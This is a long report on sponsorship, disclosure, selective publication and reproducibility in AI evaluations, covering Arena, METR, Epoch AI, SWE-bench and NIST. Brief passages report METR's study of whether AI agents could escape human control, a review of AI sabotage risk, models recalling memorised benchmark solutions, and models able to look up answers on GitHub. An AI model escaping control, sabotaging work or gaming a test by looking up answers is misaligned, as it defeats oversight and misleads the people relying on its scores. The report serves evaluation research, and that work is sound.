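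Part of the difficulty is that people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even when they know it is unreliable. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from a person trying to push their answers in a particular direction, but the warning made no significant difference.

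A perfectly rational reader would also have trouble correcting for sponsorship, because the right correction varies so much. Readers of Principled Technologies' original 2018 report knew that Intel had paid for it, but to correct its results they would have had to cut Intel's lead by almost 40 percentage points for *Ashes of the Singularity*, cut it by one point for *Counter-Strike* and raise it for *War Thunder*.

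A uniform discount can also reward the wrong companies. Suppose half of all sponsored scores are accurate and the other half are 10 points too high. A reader who knows only this should subtract 5 points from every sponsored score. If two models should both score 70, the accurate score of 70 drops to 65 and the inflated score of 80 drops to 75. The correction is right on average but wrong for both models, and the company with the inflated score still leads by 10 points.

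Disclosure can work better when readers have a second source to compare. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But the effect appeared only when both advisers' interests were clear, the conflicted advice was obviously biased and the two pieces of advice arrived together. Epoch AI's test of o3 came four months after OpenAI's, and Epoch AI had also taken money from OpenAI.

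Three experiments in *Nothing to Declare* suggest that disclosure can also discourage conflicts of interest when advisers are able to avoid them. METR can advertise that it takes no fees from AI companies, and this sets it apart more clearly if its competitors have to disclose theirs. An evaluator that can't operate without developers' money can't avoid the conflict. Sah (2023) argues in *The paradox of disclosure* that policy should shift from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

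### What a useful disclosure says

A good disclosure gives readers facts that help them decide what to check. For a sponsored AI evaluation, six facts matter most. Epoch AI's December 2024 footnote included only part of the first, but its later statement covered nearly all six.

| Fact | What it helps a reader judge | Epoch AI's later statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid, in money or in kind | Whose interests to consider | OpenAI, after the investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot |
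| Amount or scale | How much the evaluator depends on the sponsor | No figure |
| Who owns the test | Who can decide which other companies may use it | OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned |
| Who could see the questions and answers | Whether the sponsor could prepare | OpenAI, except for 50 solutions |
| Who must approve publication | Whether a bad result would have appeared | Epoch AI could publish results freely but needed permission to name OpenAI |
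| Other business between the parties | Whether the evaluator hopes for more work | OpenAI had also commissioned harder problems |

The size of a fee matters relative to the evaluator's income. A $200,000 fee is 2% of the budget of an organisation that spends $10 million a year, but 40% of the budget of one that spends $500,000. An evaluator that wants to keep its prices confidential could disclose the percentage instead of the amount.

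The disclosure should say both whether the sponsor had access to the questions and when it received them. If the sponsor finished a model before it received the questions, it could not have trained that model on them. The disclosure should also say what the sponsor agreed not to do with the questions, and whether it agreed in writing.

An evaluator should refuse any contract that lets the sponsor stay anonymous, since the sponsor could then decide when readers learn of the conflict of interest. The disclosure also needs to appear beside the score. Mindcraft named Microsoft as its sponsor on page 14, but few people who saw the headline would have read that far.

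Canada's innovation department, ISED, published advice for evaluators as part of a series by an international network of government AI testing bodies. *What information should AI evaluators share?* tells evaluators to "disclose their relationship with the model or system developer or deployer" so that readers can consider possible bias and whether they need further independent tests. That is a more realistic aim than expecting readers to adjust the score themselves.

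ISED's wording covers who paid and arguably other business dealings, but it doesn't mention how much the sponsor paid, who owns the test, or whether the sponsor can see the questions or has the right to approve publication. Epoch AI's vague footnote might have satisfied it. ISED also asks whether the test data are public or private, and FrontierMath would have counted as private even though OpenAI had most of the answers.

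The guidance is much more thorough on technical reporting. It recommends reporting the model version and settings, which would have made the two o3 scores easier to compare. ISED expects evaluators to use standard report templates more, such as one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Adding the six facts to a template would take a few lines and reveal no test questions.

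## Who decides which results are published?

A sponsor that can block reports can skew the published results without influencing any test. Suppose ten engineers compare a vendor's database with its main rival, honestly and with sensible settings, and the vendor's database wins six times. If the vendor lets only those six engineers publish, readers will find six careful studies that all favor its database. Even if each study disclosed that the vendor had approved it, readers wouldn't know about the other four.

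Database vendors have had this power since the 1980s, because they wrote it into their software licences.

### DeWitt clauses

In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, built a database benchmark with his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill. They ran it on several products and published the results, which showed that Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, telephoned the head of his department. According to a passage quoted in Alec Muffett's *The DeWitt Clause*, Ellison demanded DeWitt's dismissal and the department refused, though Muffett wondered whether that part was true. Michael Stonebraker, who helped create the rival database Ingres, was also upset by the results, according to the software company Cube, but he and DeWitt stayed friends.

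Oracle then changed its licence so that nobody could publish a benchmark of its database without its approval. Most other database vendors copied this "DeWitt clause", according to Databricks (2021), itself a database vendor. Researchers often responded by hiding the names of the products they compared, which made their results useless to anyone choosing a database. Microsoft's SQL Server licence required users to get its written approval before disclosing any benchmark result to a third party. Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* pointed out that customers accepted this term when they installed the software, even if they hadn't noticed it.

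A rule that lets the vendor approve studies before publication can mislead readers more than a complete ban, because readers may assume that the approved studies are the only ones. Under a ban, they at least know that they have no evidence.

Vendors defend the clause as protection against rigged or incompetent comparisons. Curated SQL, a database blog, answered that testers should publish their configuration and let others check it. Mindcraft's first test of Linux supports both sides, because it exaggerated NT's lead but its published settings let Linux users find the mistakes. The TPC's 60-day rule for tests of another company's product is a reasonable compromise, since members can object but the product's owner has no veto.

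Small Datum (2020), a blog on database performance, quoted a term under which users of Amazon's cloud agree that Amazon may benchmark their products and publish the results, even if their own licences forbid it. The blogger wondered whether this would let Amazon answer competitors that benchmarked its services while using a DeWitt clause to stop others from publishing benchmarks of theirs.

In November 2021, Databricks removed its DeWitt clause and urged the rest of the industry to do the same. It had just announced a record score on a TPC benchmark, so it had little to fear from comparisons. Its competitor Snowflake soon made a similar change, according to Cube, and SingleStore announced its own decision in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*. Vendors that expect to lose comparisons have less reason to follow, and Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking*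 that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests.

### How Arena turns votes into rankings

A developer doesn't need a licence clause to control which of its scores are published if the evaluator lets it choose. Critics complained that Arena let developers do this. Arena began as an academic project in 2023 and was formerly called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena.

On Arena's website, anyone can type a request and see answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described the anonymity as a protection against bias, but warned that some models might be fitted too closely to the kinds of requests popular on the site.

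Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating that best explains all the votes. Leaving ties aside, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a vote with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 20-point lead means winning about 53%. Several models can score within 20 points of each other, so a difference that few users would notice can move a model by several places in the ranking.

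Arena became a company in 2025 and that September began selling evaluations, in which its users judge models for businesses and AI developers. By the end of the year, it reported annualized sales of about $30 million. The public ranking remained free, but, as at Gartner, the companies near the top were now potential customers.

### Private versions of Llama

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Arena before it sold evaluations. They combined data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that developers were testing under false names, they also collected about 5,800 match-ups from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their identity.

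"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta on Arena shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and university laboratories had none. A developer could publish the score of its preferred variant, and the other scores stayed private.

Many of the people who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, which develops competing models and had already complained to Arena about how rarely its own model appeared. That is a reason to check their work, but they also ran an experiment. In March 2025, Cohere entered two copies of one model and two different variants of another. It did not tell Arena that the copies were identical.

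| Entries | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1,069 | 1,052 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different variants | 1,097 | 1,059 | 9 |

Each score for the identical copies had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap. A developer that published only the higher score would still have moved up four places without improving its model. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with the same margin of error, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

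Real variants differ from each other, which makes the advantage harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures must come from different simulations, because testing more variants should increase the gain, and neither measures what Meta or Google gained.

Some of the gain is real. Suppose ten variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance in the voting adds an error of the same size. The top variant will score about 22 points above the average. About 11 of those points come from luck, and the other 11 come from voters preferring that variant. Customers benefit from the real improvement if the developer releases that variant. In April 2025, Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned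 for conversation, but it released a different version for download, which ranked far lower.

Private testing also gives developers an advantage in data, because each variant brings them more of the requests that Arena's users type. Cohere collected 5.9% of the requests with one variant in the arena and 19.4% with three. The researchers then trained models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests. The model improved little on other tasks.

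### Arena's reply

Arena rejected the paper's main charge. It said that any developer could submit models for testing, that private tests helped developers learn what users wanted, and that publishing scores for models nobody else could use made no sense. It also said that it published a score only for the model a developer released, and that new votes after release would soon correct for any luck in the score.

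The last point is largely right. If 3,000 early votes left a model 11 points too high and it then received 9,000 new ones, its score would be only about 3 points too high. But journalists and customers pay most attention in the first few days. New votes also can't remove the advantage of having trained on Arena's requests, because that training improves the model's actual performance on the site.

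The claim that developers had equal access is harder to defend. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew they could test many variants, and those who didn't know would have gained little from the rule. In its reply, Arena promised to state the rule clearly and said it would mark retired models and label some scores as provisional until enough new votes had arrived. It did not accept the paper's central proposal to publish every score permanently.

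### Companies that can leave silently

AI developers have even more control over safety evaluations, because they can refuse to take part. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, a refusal that readers could at least learn about from the press.

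A company could have left METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 without outsiders finding out. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control. The companies provided their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored these models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after each company had approved the non-public information it could include.

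The companies had no right to approve that final report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But a company could leave for any reason until it approved the first piece of non-public information, so it could have read METR's private findings before deciding whether to stay. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

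Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. Several interesting details that supported METR's main claims were redacted without any note.

METR also said that its working relationships with the companies affected smaller choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, but the lack of comparisons matters more because a regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the poorest monitoring.

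### The evidence METR could not publish

For its next assessment, METR studied a single company, Anthropic, in more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. The staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

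In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish that conclusion freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of what might slow research down.

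Readers can see only part of the evidence for METR's estimate of "about twice" the earlier rate. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. A reader with only the public numbers could reasonably settle on a lower estimate than METR did, and could not tell whether the hidden evidence should change their mind.

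It's also unclear which way Anthropic would want this result to go. Rapid progress may impress customers and investors, but it may also bring forward safety measures the company has promised. Anthropic gave a different reason for the redactions, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes similar comments from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

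This reason deserves some weight, because a competitor could copy a training method from a public report, though not a benchmark score, and faster competitors could make AI development more dangerous. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any report at all.

METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The August wording could therefore be accurate and still mislead readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed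 that catastrophic risks from the models concerned were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Registering tests in advance

Oostrom found that sponsors' advantage shrank after medical journals required researchers to register drug trials in advance. An AI evaluator could similarly register the model version, tasks, number of attempts, main measure and planned publication date before testing. Readers would then notice if a report never appeared and could ask why.

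A public entry could reveal that a company was about to release a model, or help the company prepare for the evaluator's questions. To avoid this, the evaluator could publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from its text. The code would not reveal a well-prepared plan, but it would let anyone check later that the evaluator had not changed the plan.

A sponsor could file ten sealed plans and open only the one that led to a good result. To prevent this, the registry would have to publish the number of plans each sponsor had filed and open all of them on a fixed date, and somebody would have to enforce that deadline. American law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to post results within a year of finishing, but researchers at Oxford found in 2020 that only about 41% of these trials had results posted on time.

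Registration suits a fixed benchmark better than a search for dangerous behaviour, because a tester who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards needs to pursue it, and a rigid plan would get in the way. For such a search, the evaluator could register the subject, the time available and the access promised, then report separately on anything it decided to try later.

### Reporting every attempt

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant, with no right to retract it. This would end result shopping on the site, but it would also have drawbacks for developers. They often have several candidates near the end of a project and good reasons to get users' opinions before choosing one. Competitors could also learn from a full list of scores what a company had tried and abandoned.

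Publishing the number of variants after release would reveal much less and still let readers allow for the luck in the best score. Publishing the average score of the unreleased variants would help even more, without identifying any of them. Arena could also calculate the public rating only from votes cast after release, which would remove the luck without revealing anything about the unreleased variants.

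Singh and colleagues also suggested a limit, such as three variants per developer at any one time. A company could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three, so the limit would need to apply to the total tested for each release. A separate limit on the requests each developer receives would address the advantage in training data.

### Publishing withdrawals

A notice that a company left an evaluation can give only the company's name and the date. It needn't disclose any score, training method or security weakness, so trade secrets are a poor argument against it. The stronger objection is that companies may refuse to join if they can't leave quietly. METR offered companies the option to leave quietly in a voluntary pilot with no established template, and four of the most important developers took part.

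Anonymous notices would not help much in such a small industry. If readers knew that five developers were in talks with METR and saw only four in the report, they would soon guess that the notice referred to the fifth.

A fairer rule would let a company withdraw privately while it is negotiating access, but make any withdrawal public once the company has seen findings. Gartner, which doesn't need vendors' cooperation, allows no withdrawals at all, while MLPerf and the TPC let sponsors abandon an unpublished result in private.

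The notice should also cover parts of an evaluation. During METR's work at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR, which had not yet reached a conclusion, reported the change. Arena was less open about removing models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of its 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in match-ups, but Arena's official list of retired models had only 47.

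### Saying what the redactions change

An evaluator that has seen the secret evidence can tell readers whether its conclusion depends on that evidence. This protects trade secrets better than the other remedies, and METR already does it. In October 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by AI models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its 2026 assessment, METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

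Such a statement covers only what the evaluator considers a redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on private tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying data. A reader who saw only "no redactions" would be misled about how much was public.

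Readers of the statement must also trust the evaluator's judgment, including its willingness to annoy the company. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone simply to "verify" a company's claims. She also argues that opaque judgments are a poor basis for safety standards. When experts disagree about what evidence means, a single evaluator's assurance is worth less than it would be for a settled measurement such as a server's speed.

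Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercially sensitive facts about computing and training. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works less well when the company removes most of the best evidence, but other people can still be allowed to read the full report in confidence.

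A committee of the British Parliament has asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report and the missing information. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to provide either, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it confidentially. He asked for a copy by December 11. Members of Parliament may not be able to judge estimates of algorithmic progress, so a second technical evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality as METR, would probably provide a better check.

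## Can outsiders reproduce a paid AI evaluation?

A second evaluator can check an AI test by rerunning the same questions on the same model, trying new questions of the same kind, or reading the first evaluator's records. People call all three "reproducing" a result, but each requires different material and catches different errors.

| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it usually misses |
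|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The same model version, questions, prompts, tools and settings | Invented scores, lucky runs, undisclosed help | Faulty questions, answers the model saw in training |
| New questions | Access to the model, and people who can write questions of equal difficulty | Training on the test, or tuning to its questions | The reason a score changed |
| Records check | Complete logs of the model's answers and how the evaluator marked them | Marking errors, cheating by the model, broken tools | Attempts the evaluator left out of the logs |

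SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, shows why rerunning an evaluation isn't enough. Its 500 tasks come from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem report and changes the code, and automated tests hidden from the model determine whether the change works.

OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 but has since stopped reporting scores on it, giving two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of some tasks or their solutions, which they must have seen in training.

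A rerun would have missed both problems, because faulty tests reject the same correct solutions every time and a model still has the memorised answers in every run. Records of the runs helped to expose the memorised answers. In its written reasoning on one task, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly require but the software's release notes had announced.

Records also let later researchers ask questions that the first evaluator didn't. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed code from test runs that Epoch AI had stored. They would have rejected many of the changes that had passed the automated tests.

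OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. But a lower score on the new tasks doesn't prove that a model had memorised the old ones, because the new tasks may be harder.

### Getting the same model

Outsiders often can't get the AI model described in a system card, though they can buy the server described in a TPC report. SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that test without the company's help. The public version of o3 also differed from the one OpenAI had tested.

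Evaluations of models with public weights should be easier to reproduce, since anyone can keep a copy of the model, but most testers rent access from a company that runs it on its own computers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested the same open models on the same questions through many such companies and got different scores. Some companies cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised. In one case, the instruction about how hard to think never reached the model, so it scored the same at all three levels of effort.

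Epoch AI counted technical failures as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally wouldn't do, so the scores exaggerate the effect on its published results. Using the developer's own service avoids most of these faults, but that service may protect data less well, and a tester may not want to send private questions to the company whose model is being tested.

### One benchmark, many set-ups

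Companies have also reported SWE-bench Verified scores from different numbers of tasks, usually because some tasks wouldn't run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* and its article on benchmarking list several examples.

| Tester | Tasks used, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 | 477 |
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 |
| Epoch AI | 484 |
| Anthropic, for later models | 500 |

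Suppose a model solves 358 of 477 tasks, or 75.1%. On the full set of 500, it would score 71.6% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.2% if it solved them all. Leaving out tasks probably changes the score much less than this. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its own 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

The supporting software matters far more. A model needs a program, often called a scaffold, that gives it instructions, lets it run commands and shows it the results. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Two companies could therefore publish scores several points apart for equally good models without either making a mistake.

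Epoch AI's own scores changed too, rising significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on text in February 2026. It now shows only the newer results by default. The official SWE-bench site runs every model with the same very simple scaffold to make comparisons fair, but warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of that scaffold may not be comparable.

A common scaffold is the right choice for ranking models, because no developer benefits from better supporting software. But it can understate what a model does in the product customers buy. To measure the most a model can achieve, an evaluator has to adapt the scaffold to that model, which makes the result harder to compare with those of other models and gives the sponsor more room to tune for the test.

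A more troubling problem with the newer benchmark is that a model could look up solutions in a project's history or on the website GitHub, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The center hid the history and blocked the site in its own copy, but warned that the official copies might still lack these fixes. Two testers could therefore both report a "SWE-bench Pro" score when only one of them had blocked access to the answers.

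Even the computer's speed can affect the results, since a slow machine may run out of time. Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models work at the command line, adjusted the time, processing power and memory for each task in version 4.0, and fewer attempts ended in timeouts and errors.

### Sampling error on a 200-question test

Two careful testers with identical set-ups will still get different scores. Suppose a model can answer 75% of all questions of a certain kind, and an evaluator picks 200 of them at random. The standard error of the score is

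√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. About 95% of such tests will give a score between 69% and 81%.

Suppose a paid evaluator reports 80%, and a second evaluator using 200 new questions gets 75%. Even if the model is equally good at both sets, chance will produce a gap of 5 points or more about 23% of the time. Cutting the margin of error on one score from 6 points to 2 would take nine times as many questions, or 1,800.

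Rerunning the same 200 questions gives a more stable result. Suppose the model always answers 120 of them correctly, always fails 20 and has an even chance on the other 60. Its score will average 75%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points from run to run. Averaging several runs reduces that variation, but not the uncertainty about whether the 200 questions are typical. Even after a thousand runs, the average would have a standard error of about 2.4 points as an estimate of the model's score on all questions of this kind.

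Real tests vary about as much. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run the researchers picked. They still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. A small difference early in an attempt could lead the model to a different solution. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on a 198-question science test and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a range that chance could explain.

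But chance probably doesn't explain most disagreements between organisations. *Evaluation Cards* found 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. In the example above, two runs would differ by more than 5 points only about 6% of the time. That figure depends on the size of the benchmark, but different set-ups are the likelier cause of most of these gaps. Such comparisons are rare, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection had results from only one party.

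### The cost of checking

Repeating a test enough times to average out chance can be expensive. If each SWE-bench Verified task costs $2 in model use, one run of Epoch AI's 484 tasks costs $968 and eight runs cost about $7,700 per model. That is a small sum for a developer but a large one for a university group that wants to check a dozen models.

Epoch AI says testers usually average 8 to 32 runs of the 198-question science test, but it used only four to save money when it compared companies that host models. OpenRouter, a service that connects users to those companies, donated the credits for the tests on its platform. Epoch AI disclosed the gift and kept editorial control, but the study was still partly a paid evaluation under this report's definition.

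### Keeping some questions secret

Publishing a test makes it easy to rerun but also lets the questions get into training data. A holdout set reduces that problem, but one as small as FrontierMath's can reveal only a large advantage. A holdout set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer that receives a score for every version of a model can keep the best-scoring one and so gradually tune to questions it has never seen.

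Some safety tests also have to stay secret because their questions could help someone make a weapon. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its tests and publishes corrections when it finds errors in its reports. But it can correct only the errors someone notices, and few outsiders can look for them.

The same difficulty affects any hidden test. OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark was public. If it had been private, developers would have seen only low scores and might have blamed their models. Someone other than the test's author therefore needs to read a hidden test before people put much trust in its results.

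### NIST's hidden tests

A trusted body can keep the questions private and run every model itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began doing this in the summer of 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to its road map, NIST (2026) wants to act as a neutral host and use unreleased data so that developers can't train on it.

Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider supplies an original dataset and a task, and learns how well leading models do on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST planned to start testing in August 2026, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. In the first three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes, models receive text and images and answer in text.

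| Subject | Number of trials | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human DNA | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety emergencies in images | 3,000 | A cost function for detection errors |

The DNA test is large enough that chance is a minor concern. For a model with an error rate of 25%, 10,000 independent trials would give a margin of error below one percentage point.

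NIST says it will post results for all submitted systems and name the organisations behind them. This is stricter than Arena's treatment of private versions. The public leaderboard will also show the uncertainty in each score. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to submit its system.

When NIST published its road map in July, the programme had only three tests and results from one model. NIST plans four phases and eventually hundreds of tests, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. None of the first three tests measures whether a model is dangerous, so for now AITE can substitute for public capability tests but not for SecureBio's work.

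AITE also requires readers to trust the developer less and NIST and its data providers more. NIST promises to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that isn't secret. A company that supplied both a dataset and a model would know the questions in advance, so readers should be able to see who supplied each dataset.

Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is studying how to run a test when the model's owner and the test's owner don't want to share the model or the test with each other. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on private data. If this works, a second evaluator could rerun a dangerous test without holding a copy of the questions. Somebody would still have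 to read the questions to find faulty ones.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

Outsiders who can't rerun a test can still judge how the evaluator ran it if the report is detailed enough. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They came from organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies.

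STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test measures, the scores that would indicate it, and a sample question |
| Construction and marking | The number of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how well markers agreed |
| Running the model | The exact version, active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and effort used |
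| Performance | Average scores, uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Comparison | How human experts did, or another useful reference point |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any disagreements |

A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the benchmark's creators have published it elsewhere. A developer can leave out dangerous or commercially sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body and includes that body's statement about them in the report.

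STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get a high grade. The grade is still useful, because a reader of such a report could see that the test was poor.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, eight were only partly met by any report, and seven were not met at all. None of the reports included a sample question or a full account of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model.

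| Report | Most criteria met at least partly, for any one test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three researchers had also helped write STREAM, but they sent the companies their assessments for comment before finishing them. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for spring 2025, so the average report at the time was probably worse. They also thought reporting was improving, and the three reports are now well over a year old.

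The missing details could change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped develop the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The question sets also differed slightly, but the easier format had probably hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.

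A private test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report had only 33 questions. At a true score of 75%, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. Without a sample question, readers also couldn't tell whether the test covered simple facts or the ability to plan.

### Records that evaluators should keep

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union have written more practical advice for outside evaluators. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells them to keep full logs of what the model received and produced, and of how any AI judge marked the output. They should also record the model version, the company that ran it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. Someone with these records can recheck the marking years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

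The guidance recommends attempting each question several times and keeping the questions used to improve the prompts strictly separate from those used for the final score. As a rough guide, 20% to 30% of the questions should go to the final score. On a 200-question test that leaves only 40 to 60, few enough that chance becomes a problem again.

Evaluators are advised to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to find a broken set-up, but it could favour sponsors. An evaluator who looks for mistakes only when its score disagrees with the developer's will tend to end up near the developer's figure, even when that figure is wrong. A fair evaluator would look just as hard for mistakes when the two scores agree.

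The network limited this guidance to tests that software scores automatically. It leaves out attempts to get past safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of the extra problems of testing models that use tools. Many important safety evaluations fall into these groups.

### Different duties for public and confidential tests

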